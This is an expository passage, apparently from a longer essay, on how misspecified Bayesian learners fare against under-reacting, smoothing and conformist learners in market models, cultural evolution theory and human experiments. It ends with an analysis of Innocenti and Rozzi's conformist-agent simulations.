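A finite list of probabilities rarely contains the exact true value, so in practice how long a slightly wrong Bayesian survives matters more than the fact that it eventually vanishes. With two outcomes, a gap of ε between the Bayesian's nearest hypothesis and the true probability costs the Bayesian at least 2ε² per round. Easley and colleagues define the survival time as the point at which the Bayesian's expected share of the wealth falls to half, and find that it depends on how fast the rival learns. The table also gives the solution to their equation for an error of one percentage point.

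| Rival's regret | Survival time, at most of order | Rounds when ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, one unit above that of a trader who knows the truth | 1/ε² | 5,000 |
| log T | 1/ε³ | about 52,000 |
| √T | 1/ε⁴ | about 25 million |

The middle bound is loose, since 1/ε³ allows a million rounds when the error ε is one percentage point. But against a slow learner, a Bayesian with that error could easily survive until the market ends.

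### One change in the environment

So far the true probability has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that A has a 75% chance for the first 2,000 rounds and a 25% chance for the next 1,000, and that a Bayesian considers only these two values. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each B divides them by three. After 2,000 rounds there have been about 1,000 more As than Bs, so the odds are around 3^1000 to one.

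The odds then fall at the same rate as they rose, so the Bayesian would need another 2,000 rounds to get back to even. At round 3,000 it is still practically certain of 75%, even though both hypotheses were on its list from the start. Easley and colleagues prove that a single shift like this can cause a loss of at least T/23, or 130 log units here, by comparing the Bayesian with someone who bets 50% after the shift. The Bayesian loses much more than that because it keeps betting 75% on an outcome with a 25% chance. Its expected loss is about 0.55 log units per round, or roughly 549 in total.

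### Two repairs

Easley and colleagues propose a simple remedy for such shifts. After each ordinary Bayesian update in round t, the learner adds t⁻² to the weight of every hypothesis, then rescales:

new weight = (Bayesian weight + t⁻²) ÷ (1 + K × t⁻²)

where K is the number of hypotheses. By round 2,000 the addition is only one four-millionth, too small to affect the forecast. But it stops the odds against the 25% hypothesis from rising much above four million to one. After the shift, the learner needs about 28 rounds to get back to even odds, where the ordinary Bayesian needs 2,000.

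A fixed addition would add a little to the learner's regret every round. The t⁻² additions shrink so quickly that their sum over all rounds is only 1.64 per hypothesis, so with high probability the learner's regret stays below a constant if the true probability never changes. If it changes a few times, always to another value on the list, regret grows only with log T. The rule does not protect the learner when the true probability is not on the list.

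For that problem they suggest a fallback. The learner bets as a Bayesian while running a no-regret algorithm on the side with imaginary money. After each round it works out how far the algorithm's total score exceeds its own. If the shortfall ever reaches a threshold, the learner switches to the algorithm for good. The threshold is

L × √(2t × log(π²t² ÷ 6δλ))

where δ is the acceptable chance of switching by mistake, λ is the smallest prior probability on the list, and L is the log of one over the lowest probability that a forecast may give any outcome. For a market of T rounds they set δ to 1/T. A Bayesian with the right list then has at most a 1/T chance of ever switching, and its expected regret rises by no more than L. A Bayesian with the wrong list ends up with at most the algorithm's regret plus the final threshold plus L, so its average regret still goes to zero.

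But this threshold is so high that switching protects little of the learner's wealth. Suppose the market runs for a million rounds, the lowest permitted probability is 10%, and the Bayesian considers 80%, 90% and 30% when the truth is 70%. The Bayesian loses about 0.028 log units per round and reaches the threshold only around round 560,000, when the algorithm would be ahead by nearly 16,000 log units. The gap stops growing after the switch, but the Bayesian has almost no wealth left by then.

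A much lower threshold would be enough. If the true hypothesis is drawn at random with the prior's probabilities, a rival who starts with the same wealth as the Bayesian has at most a 1/M chance of ever becoming M times as rich (Ville's inequality). With three equally likely hypotheses, that chance is at most 3/M whichever one is true. A learner could therefore switch once the algorithm is three million times as rich as the Bayesian, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake. That gap is 14.9 log units, and this Bayesian would fall that far behind within several hundred rounds.

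### Reacting less than Bayes' rule prescribes

Experiments often find that people change their minds less than Bayes' rule says they should. Economists usually treat this as a bias. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, argues that it can be a sound response to misspecification, and that markets reward it. The under-reacting trader moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × Bayesian weight

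with α between 0 and 1. A lower α means a weaker reaction, and α = 1 is Bayes' rule.

In Massari's example, outcome A has a 50% chance, but a Bayesian and an under-reactor with α = 0.2 both consider only two hypotheses, that the chance is 40% or 70%. The Bayesian settles on 40%, the closer of the two, and loses about 0.020 per round forever. The under-reactor never settles. Suppose both traders have almost given up on the 70% hypothesis, and then one A and one B happen. The Bayesian multiplies that hypothesis's weight by 1.75 for the A and by 0.5 for the B, a net factor of 0.875, so the weight keeps shrinking. The under-reactor moves only a fifth as far each time, multiplying by 1.15 and then by 0.9, a net factor of 1.035, so the weight grows back.

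The under-reactor's forecast therefore keeps moving around the truth, mostly between 40% and 60%. By a rough calculation, the under-reactor loses about 0.004 per round, a fifth of the Bayesian's loss, so the Bayesian vanishes. In this example, the same happens for any α below two thirds.

Massari also proves that an under-reactor never vanishes against a Bayesian with the same list of hypotheses and the same patience, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs. With two equally likely hypotheses, α = 0.2, logarithmic utility and equal starting wealth, the under-reactor always has at least 1/32 as much wealth as the Bayesian. So under-reaction costs at most a fixed factor of wealth relative to the Bayesian when the list is right, and the under-reactor can end up with all the wealth in the market when the list is wrong.

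The second part holds only if a mixture of the hypotheses is more accurate than any one of them. The same condition applies to the traders who lean towards the price in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*. The under-reactor's forecasts follow the same path as prices in those traders' market, with its hypotheses in effect taking the place of the traders.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) study the same family of rules when the learner reacts less and less as observations accumulate. They also argue that non-Bayesian updating need not be inferior when the model is wrong. In the example above, a shrinking α would make the forecast fluctuate less, and this fluctuation is the under-reactor's only remaining source of loss.

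### Simple smoothing in a changing world

The Bayesians who lost these contests had left something out. Klumpp (2005), in *Linear Learning in Changing Environments*, tests one who has left out nothing. The world is in one of two states and switches with a 5% chance each period. A signal matches the current state 75% of the time, and the learner earns one unit for guessing the next signal correctly. The Bayesian knows all these numbers and uses them properly. Its competitors simply take a running average:

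new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × latest signal

The best value of α in this setting is about 0.22, at which a signal loses half its influence in 2.8 periods. This smoother guesses differently from the Bayesian in only 2% of periods, mostly when the Bayesian's belief is close to 50:50 and a different guess barely lowers the expected payoff. It earns 99.84% of the Bayesian's payoff. Poorly chosen values do worse. With α = 0.05 the smoother disagrees with the Bayesian 20% of the time because it reacts too slowly, and with α = 0.45 it disagrees 12.5% of the time because it mistakes stray signals for real changes.

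Klumpp then tested the rules against each other. Half the starting population were Bayesians, and the rest were smoothers with fifty different values of α. Every 50 periods, each type's share changed in proportion to its earnings. Klumpp deducted 0.001 per period from the Bayesians' earnings for their harder calculations, about 0.15% of their payoff. At first the Bayesians gained ground, because most of the smoothers had bad values of α. After about 800 rounds of selection, the bad smoothers had mostly disappeared and the good ones began to take over. After about 4,500 rounds, the Bayesians were virtually extinct.

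The margin was narrow. In the earlier simulation the best smoother earned 0.16% less than the Bayesian, about the size of the computing charge. All the learners in the selection run saw the same signals, so luck may have influenced the result. The payoffs also suit rough methods, since a guess is simply right or wrong. In a market, the smoother would lose money through overconfidence even when its guess was the same as the Bayesian's. But when two rules are almost equally accurate, even a small difference in computing charges can decide which one survives.

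### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the losers had bad priors. Nothing in Bayes' rule requires a learner to assume that one hypothesis holds for ever. A hypothesis can be a whole history, such as "75% until round 2,000, then 25%". Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, describe a family of learners who spread their prior over histories like this. The best-known method, fixed share, assumes a constant chance a of a change each round. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) explains it as behaving like an ordinary Bayesian with probability 1 − a, and otherwise redistributing all the weight according to the prior. With K equally likely hypotheses this gives

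new weight = (1 − a) × Bayesian weight + a ÷ K

The t⁻² repair is the same formula with a = Kt⁻² ÷ (1 + Kt⁻²), so the repaired learner is still a Bayesian, one who expects changes to become rarer over time.

This kind of prior protects a learner against change and loses little if no change comes. With two hypotheses and no change, a version from Koolen and de Rooij loses at most 1.7 log units to the better hypothesis, against 0.7 for an ordinary Bayesian. The extra unit is a factor of 2.7 in wealth. If the better hypothesis changes once, at round 2,000, the loss is at most about 14 log units, whereas the ordinary Bayesian in the earlier example lost 549. The learner still has to guess how often changes will come. One who expects them at a constant rate loses a little every round in a stable world, and its share of wealth eventually shrinks to nothing against a Bayesian who expected no change.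 One who expects them to become rarer loses more at each successive change, roughly in proportion to log t.

If the true value may be missing from the list, a Bayesian could include every value in between, but Massari has three objections. First, a Bayesian with a broader prior learns more slowly, so if the truth was on the short list after all, an under-reactor who kept that list drives the broader Bayesian out. Second, some models may be impossible to blend, such as a regression and a machine-learning algorithm. Third, a Bayesian who is certain that the truth is on the list sees no reason to extend it.

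The objection about blending seems weak, because a learner can average two models' forecasts and treat each possible set of weights as a separate hypothesis. The point about certainty applies more to an idealised Bayesian than to a person or company choosing a method in advance. Considering more hypotheses does slow learning, but only modestly. When the truth is 50% and the short list is 40% and 70%, the under-reactor with α = 0.2 loses roughly 40 log units over 10,000 rounds. A Bayesian who considers every probability loses about 5, the usual loss from learning one unknown parameter, so the under-reactor would also vanish in competition with this Bayesian.

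A Bayesian can be robust, but only by giving up the constant regret that let Bayesians with short, correct lists of hypotheses drive everyone else out. A trader choosing a method will usually prefer a broad prior, because they can't know that their short list is right. Selection across a market can still favour narrow priors. If thousands of traders hold different short lists, one list may contain the truth by luck, and its owner will slowly displace the more careful traders.

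## The case for conformity in the theory of cultural evolution

The traders in the last two sections mostly relied on their own evidence, and their mistakes cost them only money. Someone who uses trial and error to find out which berries are poisonous could die. Other lessons take too long to learn from experience. Henrich and Boyd give the example of skin cancer, which may appear 20 or 30 years after the sun exposure that caused it, so hardly anyone could discover the link alone.

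In their theory of cultural evolution, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson conclude that people should rely heavily on copying when individual learning is inaccurate or takes a lot of effort, provided that the environment doesn't change too quickly and not too many people move between habitats (summarised in Kandler and Laland, 2013).

### Why the majority is a good guide

If each person independently picks the better of two behaviours 60% of the time, a learner who copies one person at random is also right 60% of the time. A conformist who copies the majority, without trying either behaviour, is right 68% of the time when observing five people, 85% when observing 25, and 98% when observing 101. If each person is right only 55% of the time, the majority of 25 is still right 69% of the time.

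The same arithmetic means that conformity hurts the learner when most people are wrong. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of a group of 25 is right only 15% of the time. Conformity therefore works only if something else keeps the better behaviour in use by more than half of the population.

In Boyd and Richerson's 1985 model, learning makes the better behaviour common in each of two habitats, while migrants keep bringing in behaviour that suits the other habitat. A learner who copies the majority is less likely to pick up the migrants' behaviour than one who copies at random, so natural selection favours conformity.

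### Henrich and Boyd's simulations

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, saw a weakness in this model. After a sudden change in the environment, the newly useful behaviour is rare and the outdated one is common, so strong conformity should preserve the outdated one. Henrich and Boyd wrote their 1998 paper partly in response, with a model in which environments differ from place to place and also change over time.

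The model has two behaviours, each suited to one of two environments. Each generation, people copy their elders, try to work out the better behaviour for themselves, and sometimes move to another group. Those with the wrong behaviour are then more likely to die. Genes control how much people rely on copying (L) and how strongly they favour the majority when they copy (D). Both run from 0 to 1. At the start, 99.99% of the population learn entirely for themselves, and the rest carry the other 399 combinations of L and D.

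People act on their own evidence only when it is clear enough, and copy otherwise. In many of the simulations, someone who always relied on their own evidence would be right 84.1% of the time. A reading has this accuracy, for example, if it averages +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner who acts only on readings above +1 or below −1 is right 95.6% of the times they act on one, but has to copy the 47.7% of the time that the reading falls in between.

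Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations of 300,000 generations each. When the environment had a 2% chance of changing each generation, the simulated people ended up copying others 67% of the time, and D, the strength of conformity, was close to 1. When the chance was 30%, they copied only 20% of the time, but D was still above 0.8. Conformity collapsed only when the chance rose above about 40%. D also stayed above 0.9 when the accuracy of individual learning was anywhere from about 62% to 94.5%.

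A calculation with the readings above helps explain why conformity survived Tooby's objection. Suppose the environment has just changed, and only 5% of people have the behaviour that is now better. The table shows the share who have it in later generations, ignoring deaths and migration. The majority copiers look at three people and copy the behaviour that at least two of them share.

| Generations after the change | Undecided people copy at random | Undecided people copy the majority |
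|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 85.8% | 89.8% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 96.3% |
| Long run | 95.6% | 97.6% |

People with clear readings bring the better behaviour to about half the population in one generation, and conformity then helps it spread. Tooby's worry is more serious when people copy more. If they act only on readings above +2 or below −2, they copy 84% of the time, and the better behaviour takes eight generations to reach half the population under majority copying, compared with four under random copying. In the simulations, frequent change also reduced reliance on copying, which kept this delay short.

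### Where the advantage narrows

Henrich and Boyd's result depends on people being able to discover either behaviour on their own. A new invention may be too difficult for most people to work out alone. If 1% of the population has it, a learner who copies the majority of three people has a 0.03% chance of adopting it. *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) cites a 2007 paper by Kimmo Eriksson, Magnus Enquist and Stefano Ghirlanda for the point that conformity can hinder cumulative cultural evolution within a group. This is a serious problem for the theory, because Boyd and Richerson (1996) treat cumulative improvement as the main benefit of learning by observation.

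Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, explain that conformity is generally useful when conditions differ between places, but less so when they change over time. Migrants benefit from following the majority because they arrive among people who mostly know what works locally, whereas a change over time makes everyone's behaviour outdated at once. Henrich and Boyd simulated both kinds of variation and found that conformity weakened when they removed migration. Without newcomers, most people in a group already behaved correctly, so copying the majority was hardly better than copying a person picked at random.

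More options strengthen the case for conformity. Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012) extended the earlier models beyond two behaviours and predicted a stronger conformist bias as the number of behaviours grows. With more ways to be wrong, people who are wrong are less likely to agree with one another. Suppose three people are each right 60% of the time, and two of them agree while the third disagrees. The pair is right 60% of the time with two options, and 83% of the time with six options if mistakes are spread evenly over the other five.

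All these calculations assume that the same behaviour is best for everyone. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* points out that rigid conformity works well under this assumption but is a great handicap when learners and the people they copy need different things. Learners therefore have a reason to check who is in the majority before following it.

### Bayesian learners who follow the majority

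In Henrich and Boyd's model, conformity is a separate inherited tendency. Perreault and colleagues model Bayesian learners without this tendency, who weigh their own evidence against other people's behaviour. Selection determines how much weight they give each.

*Evolution of Social Learning with Payoff and Content Bias* (2021) extends this model and describes how it works. Each learner gets a noisy reading from the environment and observes several members of the previous generation. If both environments are equally likely, Bayes' rule tells the learner to adopt behaviour 1 whenever

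g × reading + (number of people seen with behaviour 1 − number seen with behaviour 2) > 0

where positive readings favour behaviour 1 and g is the weight on the learner's own reading. The best value of g depends on how accurate the reading is and on what share of the previous generation behaved correctly. Learners can't observe either of these, so in the model they inherit g, and those with a better value are more likely to survive.

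With the same readings as before, which average +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of y changes the log odds by 2y. If a share p of the previous generation behaved correctly, each person observed changes them by log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The best g is therefore

g = 2 ÷ log(p ÷ (1 − p))

The best g falls from 4.9 when 60% of people behaved correctly to 0.68 when 95% did, and a lower g means more weight on social evidence. This is one reason selection favours heavy weight on social evidence in slowly changing environments, where the better behaviour has time to become common. Selection also favours it when readings of the environment are noisy. If their standard deviation rises from 1 to 3, the best g falls by a factor of nine.

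The same rule explains why Perreault and colleagues expect conformity wherever there is social learning. Suppose 80% of the previous generation behaved correctly, and a learner with the original readings sees three people with behaviour 1 and two with behaviour 2. The odds are then four to one that behaviour 1 is better, so the learner adopts it unless the reading is below −0.69. The chance of adopting behaviour 1 is 95% if it is the better behaviour and 38% if it is the worse one, or about 84% overall. This is well above the 60% of observed people who had behaviour 1, so the learner fits the usual definition of conformity even though it is only applying Bayes' rule.

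The formula also gives more weight to larger groups. Six people against four count for twice as much as three against two, although the majority's share is the same. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) gives a similar explanation of why people in experiments conform more to larger majorities.

A Bayesian doesn't always side with the majority. *Evolution of Social Learning with Payoff and Content Bias* finds that selection favours a bias towards one behaviour if the environment it suits is much more common than the other, or if it offers a much larger gain when it is the right one. A learner may then adopt that behaviour even when fewer than half of the people observed have it. Selection in these models therefore produces Bayesians with well-chosen assumptions, who often behave like conformists.

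### Copying the majority or copying the successful

Learners who can see how well others are doing can also copy the most successful. This can spread a useful behaviour while it is still rare, which conformity prevents. The same 2021 paper adds information about payoffs to the Bayesian model, and in its simulations of 10,000 agents this information generally helped unless it was very noisy. It helped most when the environment changed quickly or when learners' own evidence was barely better than chance.

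Even so, a Bayesian should be cautious about a lone success, which may just be luck. The model implies that a given payoff advantage should count for only 36% as much when one person in ten has a new behaviour as when five do. Rare improvements therefore spread slowly even among learners who can see their higher payoffs.

Luck can mislead someone who copies only the top earner. Suppose five people use a better option and 95 use a worse one, and payoffs vary equally around each option's average. The luckiest of the 95 will typically earn about 2.5 standard deviations above the worse option's average, while the luckiest of the five will earn only about 1.2 above the better option's average. Unless the better option's average is at least 1.3 standard deviations higher, the top earner will usually be using the worse option.

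Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-control of social learning strategies*, simulated agents that chose repeatedly between options with random rewards. Halfway through each run, the better option became the worse one. Some agents learned by trial and error, and others copied either the top earner or the majority. When rewards were predictable, populations with top-earner copiers recovered faster after the change, but both kinds of copying did about equally well by the end. When rewards were noisy, populations with majority copiers again did worse just after the change but earned more by the end.

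Yaman and colleagues then tested agents that switched between strategies. In one of the most successful designs, agents explored for themselves after a change, copied the majority once its choice had the highest average reward, and otherwise copied the top earner if rewards were predictable. An evolutionary search found the same rule. In a competition among 5,000 agents, repeated 112 times, those using this rule were among the agents that came to dominate.

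This is weaker support for conformity than it seems. The agents followed the majority only after checking that its choice had the highest average reward, so they were also copying success. Averaging rewards over everyone who made a choice avoids the risk of copying someone who earned the most by luck, but learners can't do this if they know only how many people made each choice.

Hong, in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, models learners who use both kinds of information at once. With equal weights on the two, a learner who sees both behaviours adopts one of them with probability

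(number of people seen with it ± D + its payoff) ÷ (number of people seen + sum of both payoffs)

The learner adds D for the more common behaviour and subtracts it for the less common one. The table gives the learner's chance of adopting the better behaviour after observing three people, when the better behaviour has a payoff of 1.5 and the worse one has a payoff of 1.

| Strength of conformity, D | One of the three has the better behaviour | Two of the three have it |
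|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.5% | 63.6% |
| 0.5 | 36.4% | 72.7% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 81.8% |

Random copying would give 33.3% and 66.7%. Without conformity, the better behaviour spreads while it is rare but does worse than under random copying once it is common. With full conformity, it declines while it is rare but does better than under random copying once it is common. Only the intermediate level of conformity beats random copying in both cases, so it can spread the better behaviour from a small minority to the whole population.

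Hong then let D evolve in simulated populations of 1,000 agents that chose between behaviours for 20 traits, with alternatives arriving every ten generations. Averaged over 2,000 runs, D settled at a moderate positive value, whereas Henrich and Boyd had found values close to the maximum. Hong's explanation is that Henrich and Boyd's learners can test behaviours for themselves, while Hong's learn about payoffs only from the people they observe. Under strong conformity, Hong's learners may never see the better behaviour.

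### Experiments on people

Muthukrishna and colleagues tested several of these predictions at the University of British Columbia. They recruited 101 people, mostly students, and analysed data from the 74 who passed both attention checks. In the first experiment, participants in groups of five to 11 saw two to six lines for three seconds and picked the longest. They then saw the real choices of the others in their group and answered again, and only the second answer affected their pay.

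Participants changed just over 10% of their answers after seeing the others' choices when there were two lines, and almost 30% when there were six. For participants to have an even chance of choosing a line, 75% of the others had to have picked it when there were two lines, but only 35% when there were six. Nakahashi and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, but with lower thresholds of 50% and 17%. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that the thresholds were higher because participants also relied on what they saw themselves, which the theory leaves out.

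In the second experiment, participants compared 30 pairs of lines. The computer replaced up to 40% of the other people's answers with random ones, and participants knew the rate. They changed about 16% of their answers when all the social information was real and 11% when 40% of it was random.

Muthukrishna and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's choices to see whether the chance of picking an option rose more steeply than its popularity. By this measure, 97% of participants were conformist in the first experiment and 91% in the second. At the most common steepness in the second experiment, a person had about a 73% chance of choosing an option that 60% of the others had picked. People with higher IQ scores changed their answers less often, but the conformist bias was strongest among those with low or high scores.

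These percentages are good evidence that people give extra weight to majorities, but not that they have a separate instinct to conform. A Bayesian who combined a quick look at the lines with other people's answers would behave similarly. The individual curves are also rough, because each participant made only ten choices in the first experiment. That same year, Acerbi and colleagues questioned whether there was strong evidence for conformist transmission at all, because much of the research relied on S-shaped curves that other kinds of learning can produce.

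Deffner and colleagues tested more directly when people conform. In their experiment, 200 people played a farming game in groups of four, choosing one of four crops in each of 100 rounds. They could see which crops the others had planted but not how much the others had earned. Every five rounds, two players swapped groups and had to learn which crop grew best in their new region. At other times, the best crop changed in both regions at once. Participants relied more on conformist learning after moving than after a change that affected everybody, as the theory predicts. They copied others less as they gained experience in a new region, but when they did copy, they still favoured the majority.

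People don't conform in every task. In *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021) found a small tendency to copy successful players in a cooperation game, but no conformity. In such games each person can often earn more by letting others cooperate, so a popular choice may not pay best. Muthukrishna and colleagues note that two earlier experiments that found no conformist bias also lacked a right answer or any reward for performance. Without a right answer, the majority's choice gives a learner no information about which option is better.

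## A model in which conformists beat standard Bayesian agents

Innocenti and Rozzi's model is set in something like a financial market, where every agent receives private news, updates on it by Bayes' rule and risks having to leave if its belief is inaccurate. The types of agent differ only in how reliable they take the news to be. Conformists in this model let the average belief guide that judgement, whereas the conformists of cultural evolution copy what most people do. The model's conformists become the largest group, well ahead of agents who know exactly how reliable the news is.

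### Five ways to read the same news

In the basic version, a firm does either well or badly each period. Its chance of doing well, q, never changes, and nobody knows what q is. Each period, every agent gets a private signal about the firm's performance in that period that is correct 75% of the time. Agents start 50% confident that the firm is doing well and carry their belief over from one period to the next.

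Standard agents know that signals are correct 75% of the time, so each signal multiplies or divides their odds by three. The other four types don't know this. After seeing each signal, they treat it as either weak (correct 60% of the time) or strong (correct 90% of the time). A weak signal changes their odds by a factor of 1.5 and a strong one by a factor of nine.

Over-confident agents treat news that supports their current view as strong and news that contradicts it as weak. Under-confident agents do the reverse. Conformists treat news as strong or weak depending on which leaves their belief closer to the anchor, the population's average belief in the previous period. Anti-conformists choose whichever takes their belief further from it.

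The table gives a conformist's choices when the anchor is 70%.

| Belief before the signal | Belief after good news | Belief after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% (treats it as strong) | 22% (treats it as weak) |
| 70% | 78% (treats it as weak) | 61% (treats it as weak) |
| 95% | 97% (treats it as weak) | 68% (treats it as strong) |

A conformist whose belief is close to the group average discounts all news and changes that belief little. One whose belief is far from the average gives the most weight to news that points back towards it.

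Every ten periods, some agents exit, and an agent is more likely to exit the larger its error is relative to everyone else's. Newcomers of random type replace them, each starting with a belief of 50%. Innocenti and Rozzi measure an agent's error as the squared difference between its belief and q, whereas the market models use a logarithmic score.

### Why leaning on the average can help

An agent's expected squared error is the sum of its squared bias and its variance. The bias is the gap between q and the agent's average belief across the signals it might receive. The variance measures how widely its belief scatters around that average.

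If q is 70%, good signals arrive 60% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. A standard agent who has seen six good signals and four bad ones is 90% confident that the firm is doing well. With four good and six bad, it is 10% confident. Averaged over all runs of ten signals, its belief is about 72%, so it has almost no bias. But its expected squared error is 0.117, nearly all of it because its belief varies so much from run to run.

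Now suppose an agent takes the midpoint between this belief and a fixed anchor of 65%. Halving the distance to a fixed point cuts the variance to a quarter, and the expected squared error falls to 0.029. With an anchor of 50%, which is 20 points too low, the error is 0.038, still lower than without an anchor.

Innocenti and Rozzi give the general condition. Let λ be the weight an agent puts on its own Bayesian belief, with the rest on the anchor. Let b be the bias of its own belief, σ² the variance of that belief, and d the anchor's distance from q. Leaning on the anchor changes the expected squared error by

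(λb + (1 − λ)d)² − b² − (1 − λ²)σ²

If the anchor is at least as close to q as the agent's own belief is on average, this is always negative, so leaning helps. If the anchor is further away, leaning helps only when the agent's own belief varies enough for the drop in variance to outweigh the extra bias.

The condition fails when q is 100%. The firm then does well in every period, and a standard agent's belief correctly approaches certainty. The anchor can't approach certainty because newcomers keep arriving with a belief of 50%. Innocenti and Rozzi prove that in this case an agent who averages its belief with the anchor keeps making errors, while a standard agent's error tends to zero. Unlucky agents and recent arrivals can still gain from leaning toward the anchor, since their beliefs lag behind the average.

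Conformists in the full model can't average, because they can only choose between two readings of each signal, but their choices have a similar effect. When q is 70%, a standard agent's log odds rise by 0.22 per period on average. A conformist who is far more confident than the crowd gains 0.41 from each good signal and loses 2.20 from each bad one, so its log odds fall by 0.64 per period on average until it is closer to the crowd again.

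All this depends on the anchor staying near q. Innocenti and Rozzi prove that exits tend to leave behind agents with smaller errors, which repeatedly pulls the surviving beliefs towards q. In their simulations with q at 90%, the anchor was on average 2.6 percentage points away from q. Some of this accuracy comes from the exits, because the exit rule uses the true value of q and none of the agents tries to work it out.

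The formula treats the anchor as fixed, which is right for a single period, given the past. Over many periods the anchor moves because all the agents receive signals about the same firm, so a run of bad periods lowers everyone's belief at once. Innocenti and Rozzi therefore rely on simulations for the average over time.

### What happened in the simulations

Innocenti and Rozzi ran 100 simulations for each of five values of q. Each simulation had 500 agents and ran for 700 periods. The table gives each type's average share of the population in the long run.

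| Type | q = 50% | q = 60% | q = 70% | q = 80% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | 40.0% | 38.4% | 39.5% | 42.1% | 42.9% |
| Standard | 15.3% | 15.9% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 21.5% |
| Under-confident | 24.8% | 23.4% | 21.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Over-confident | 9.7% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 17.4% |
| Anti-conformist | 10.1% | 11.1% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 7.7% |

When other types compete alongside conformists and standard agents, conformists are always the largest group but never a majority. Against standard agents alone, they make up 67.5% of the population when q is 50% and 58.5% when q is 90%.

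The order of the other types depends on how predictable the firm is. Under-confident agents stay near 50%, so their error is about (q − ½)². An agent who becomes certain that the firm is doing well has an error of (1 − q)². These errors are equal when q is 75%. Under-confident agents in fact clearly outnumber standard agents at 70%, barely outnumber them at 80% and do not outnumber them at 90%.

Innocenti and Rozzi then changed the assumptions one at a time. The ranges in this table cover the same five values of q.

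| Change to the model | Conformists | Standard agents |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's performance depends on the previous period | 38–41% | 15–22% |
| The average belief determines half of the firm's chance of doing well | 36–43% | 16–21% |
| The average belief determines all of it | 32–42% | 16–22% |
| Signals are correct 85% of the time | 36–43% | 13–20% |
| The two readings are 70% and 80% | 26–34% | 17–19% |
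| Newcomers start at the average belief | 35–46% | 13–17% |

In the first variation, good periods tend to follow good periods, which hardly changes the shares. With q at 70%, a firm does well 79% of the time after a good period and 50% of the time after a bad one.

The second and third variations make beliefs partly self-fulfilling, as when investors' optimism helps a firm raise money. Conformists do slightly worse when q is low. But the exit rule still measures error from q, even when the average belief alone determines how the firm does. The third variation therefore tests whether agents stay near a fixed number, and gives little evidence about whether they predict the firm's performance.

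More precise signals make the anchor less steady, because agents receive the same news more often and their beliefs move together. When q is 90%, the anchor's average distance from q rises from 2.6 to 4.0 points, and the conformists' share falls from 43% to 36%. When q is 50%, the conformists' share rises slightly, because precise signals push the other types towards extreme beliefs, which hurt them when the firm is unpredictable.

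Conformists do worst when the two readings are close together, because this gives them less control over where their belief ends up. At q = 80%, they make up only 26% of the population, compared with 20% for under-confident agents and 19% for standard agents.

The conformists' lead is also less consistent between runs in some of these variations. The standard deviation of their share is two to four percentage points in the basic version, but 13 to 20 points in the last three variations. Conformists still come first on average over 100 runs, but another type could easily be ahead at the end of a single run.

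In the September 2025 version of the paper, Innocenti and Rozzi used a harsher exit rule that removed every agent with an above-average error. With signals that were correct 70% of the time, conformists held between 45% and 75% of the population, so the size of their lead depends a good deal on details like these. They remained the largest type when exits came every five or every 20 periods, and in populations of only 50 or 10 agents.

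### Agents who treat a changing state as fixed

The firm's performance is a fresh draw each period, so earlier signals contain no information about whether the firm is doing well now. The standard Bayesian agents make the serious mistake of adding up all the signals they have ever received, as if they all described the same unchanging fact.

In effect, a standard agent considers only two hypotheses, that the firm always does well and that it always does badly. Good signals should arrive 75% of the time under the first and 25% under the second. When q is 70%, they arrive 60% of the time, which fits neither. Like any misspecified Bayesian, the agent becomes certain of the closer hypothesis. After 100 signals, 60 of them good, its odds that the firm is doing well are about 3.5 billion to one. Innocenti and Rozzi prove that for any q between 50% and 100%, the agent's error tends to (1 − q)²,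 which is 0.09 when q is 70%.

An agent could avoid this by estimating q. Good signals have a frequency of 0.25 + 0.5q, so an agent that knows signals are correct 75% of the time can count the good ones and solve for q. If 60% are good, the estimate of q is 70%. Its error tends to zero as the number of signals grows.

An agent that estimates q would do better than a standard one early on too. When q is 70%, a Bayesian who starts by treating every value of q as equally likely has an expected squared error of 0.033 after ten signals and about 0.009 after 100. The standard agent's errors are 0.117 and about 0.094. None of the five types estimates q, so the simulations show that conformists beat a Bayesian with the wrong hypotheses, but not how they would do against one with the right hypotheses.

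That contest could be close. When q is 90%, an agent using only its own signals would need nearly 800 periods, more than the whole simulation lasts, to get as close to q as the anchor is on average. When q is 60% and signals are correct 85% of the time, the anchor is off by 14 points on average, and the same agent would need only about 16 periods to match it. Estimators who lived long enough would have the advantage, and the exit rule favours old agents with small errors. An estimator could also use the anchor as evidence, as a Bayesian should.

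A related mismatch is that agents judge whether the firm is doing well now, but survive according to how close their beliefs are to q, its long-run chance of doing well. Suppose an agent knows that q is 70% and that signals are correct 75% of the time. The correct probability that the firm is doing well now is 87.5% after good news and 43.75% after bad news. An agent with these correct beliefs would have an average squared error of 0.046 under the exit rule. To have zero error, it would have to ignore the news and always answer 70%.

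The 2025 version includes a setting that partly avoids both problems. The firm's performance stays the same for ten periods, and Innocenti and Rozzi measure error against that actual performance. A newly arrived standard agent then has the right model for its first ten signals. Conformists still come first, with about 45% of the population whatever the value of q. This is better evidence for conformists than the basic version provides, but it still doesn't show that they beat correct Bayesians. Standard agents who survive into the next ten periods remain as certain as before, even though the firm's performance may have changed, whereas a correct Bayesian would know that a new draw was due.

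### The defence from experiments

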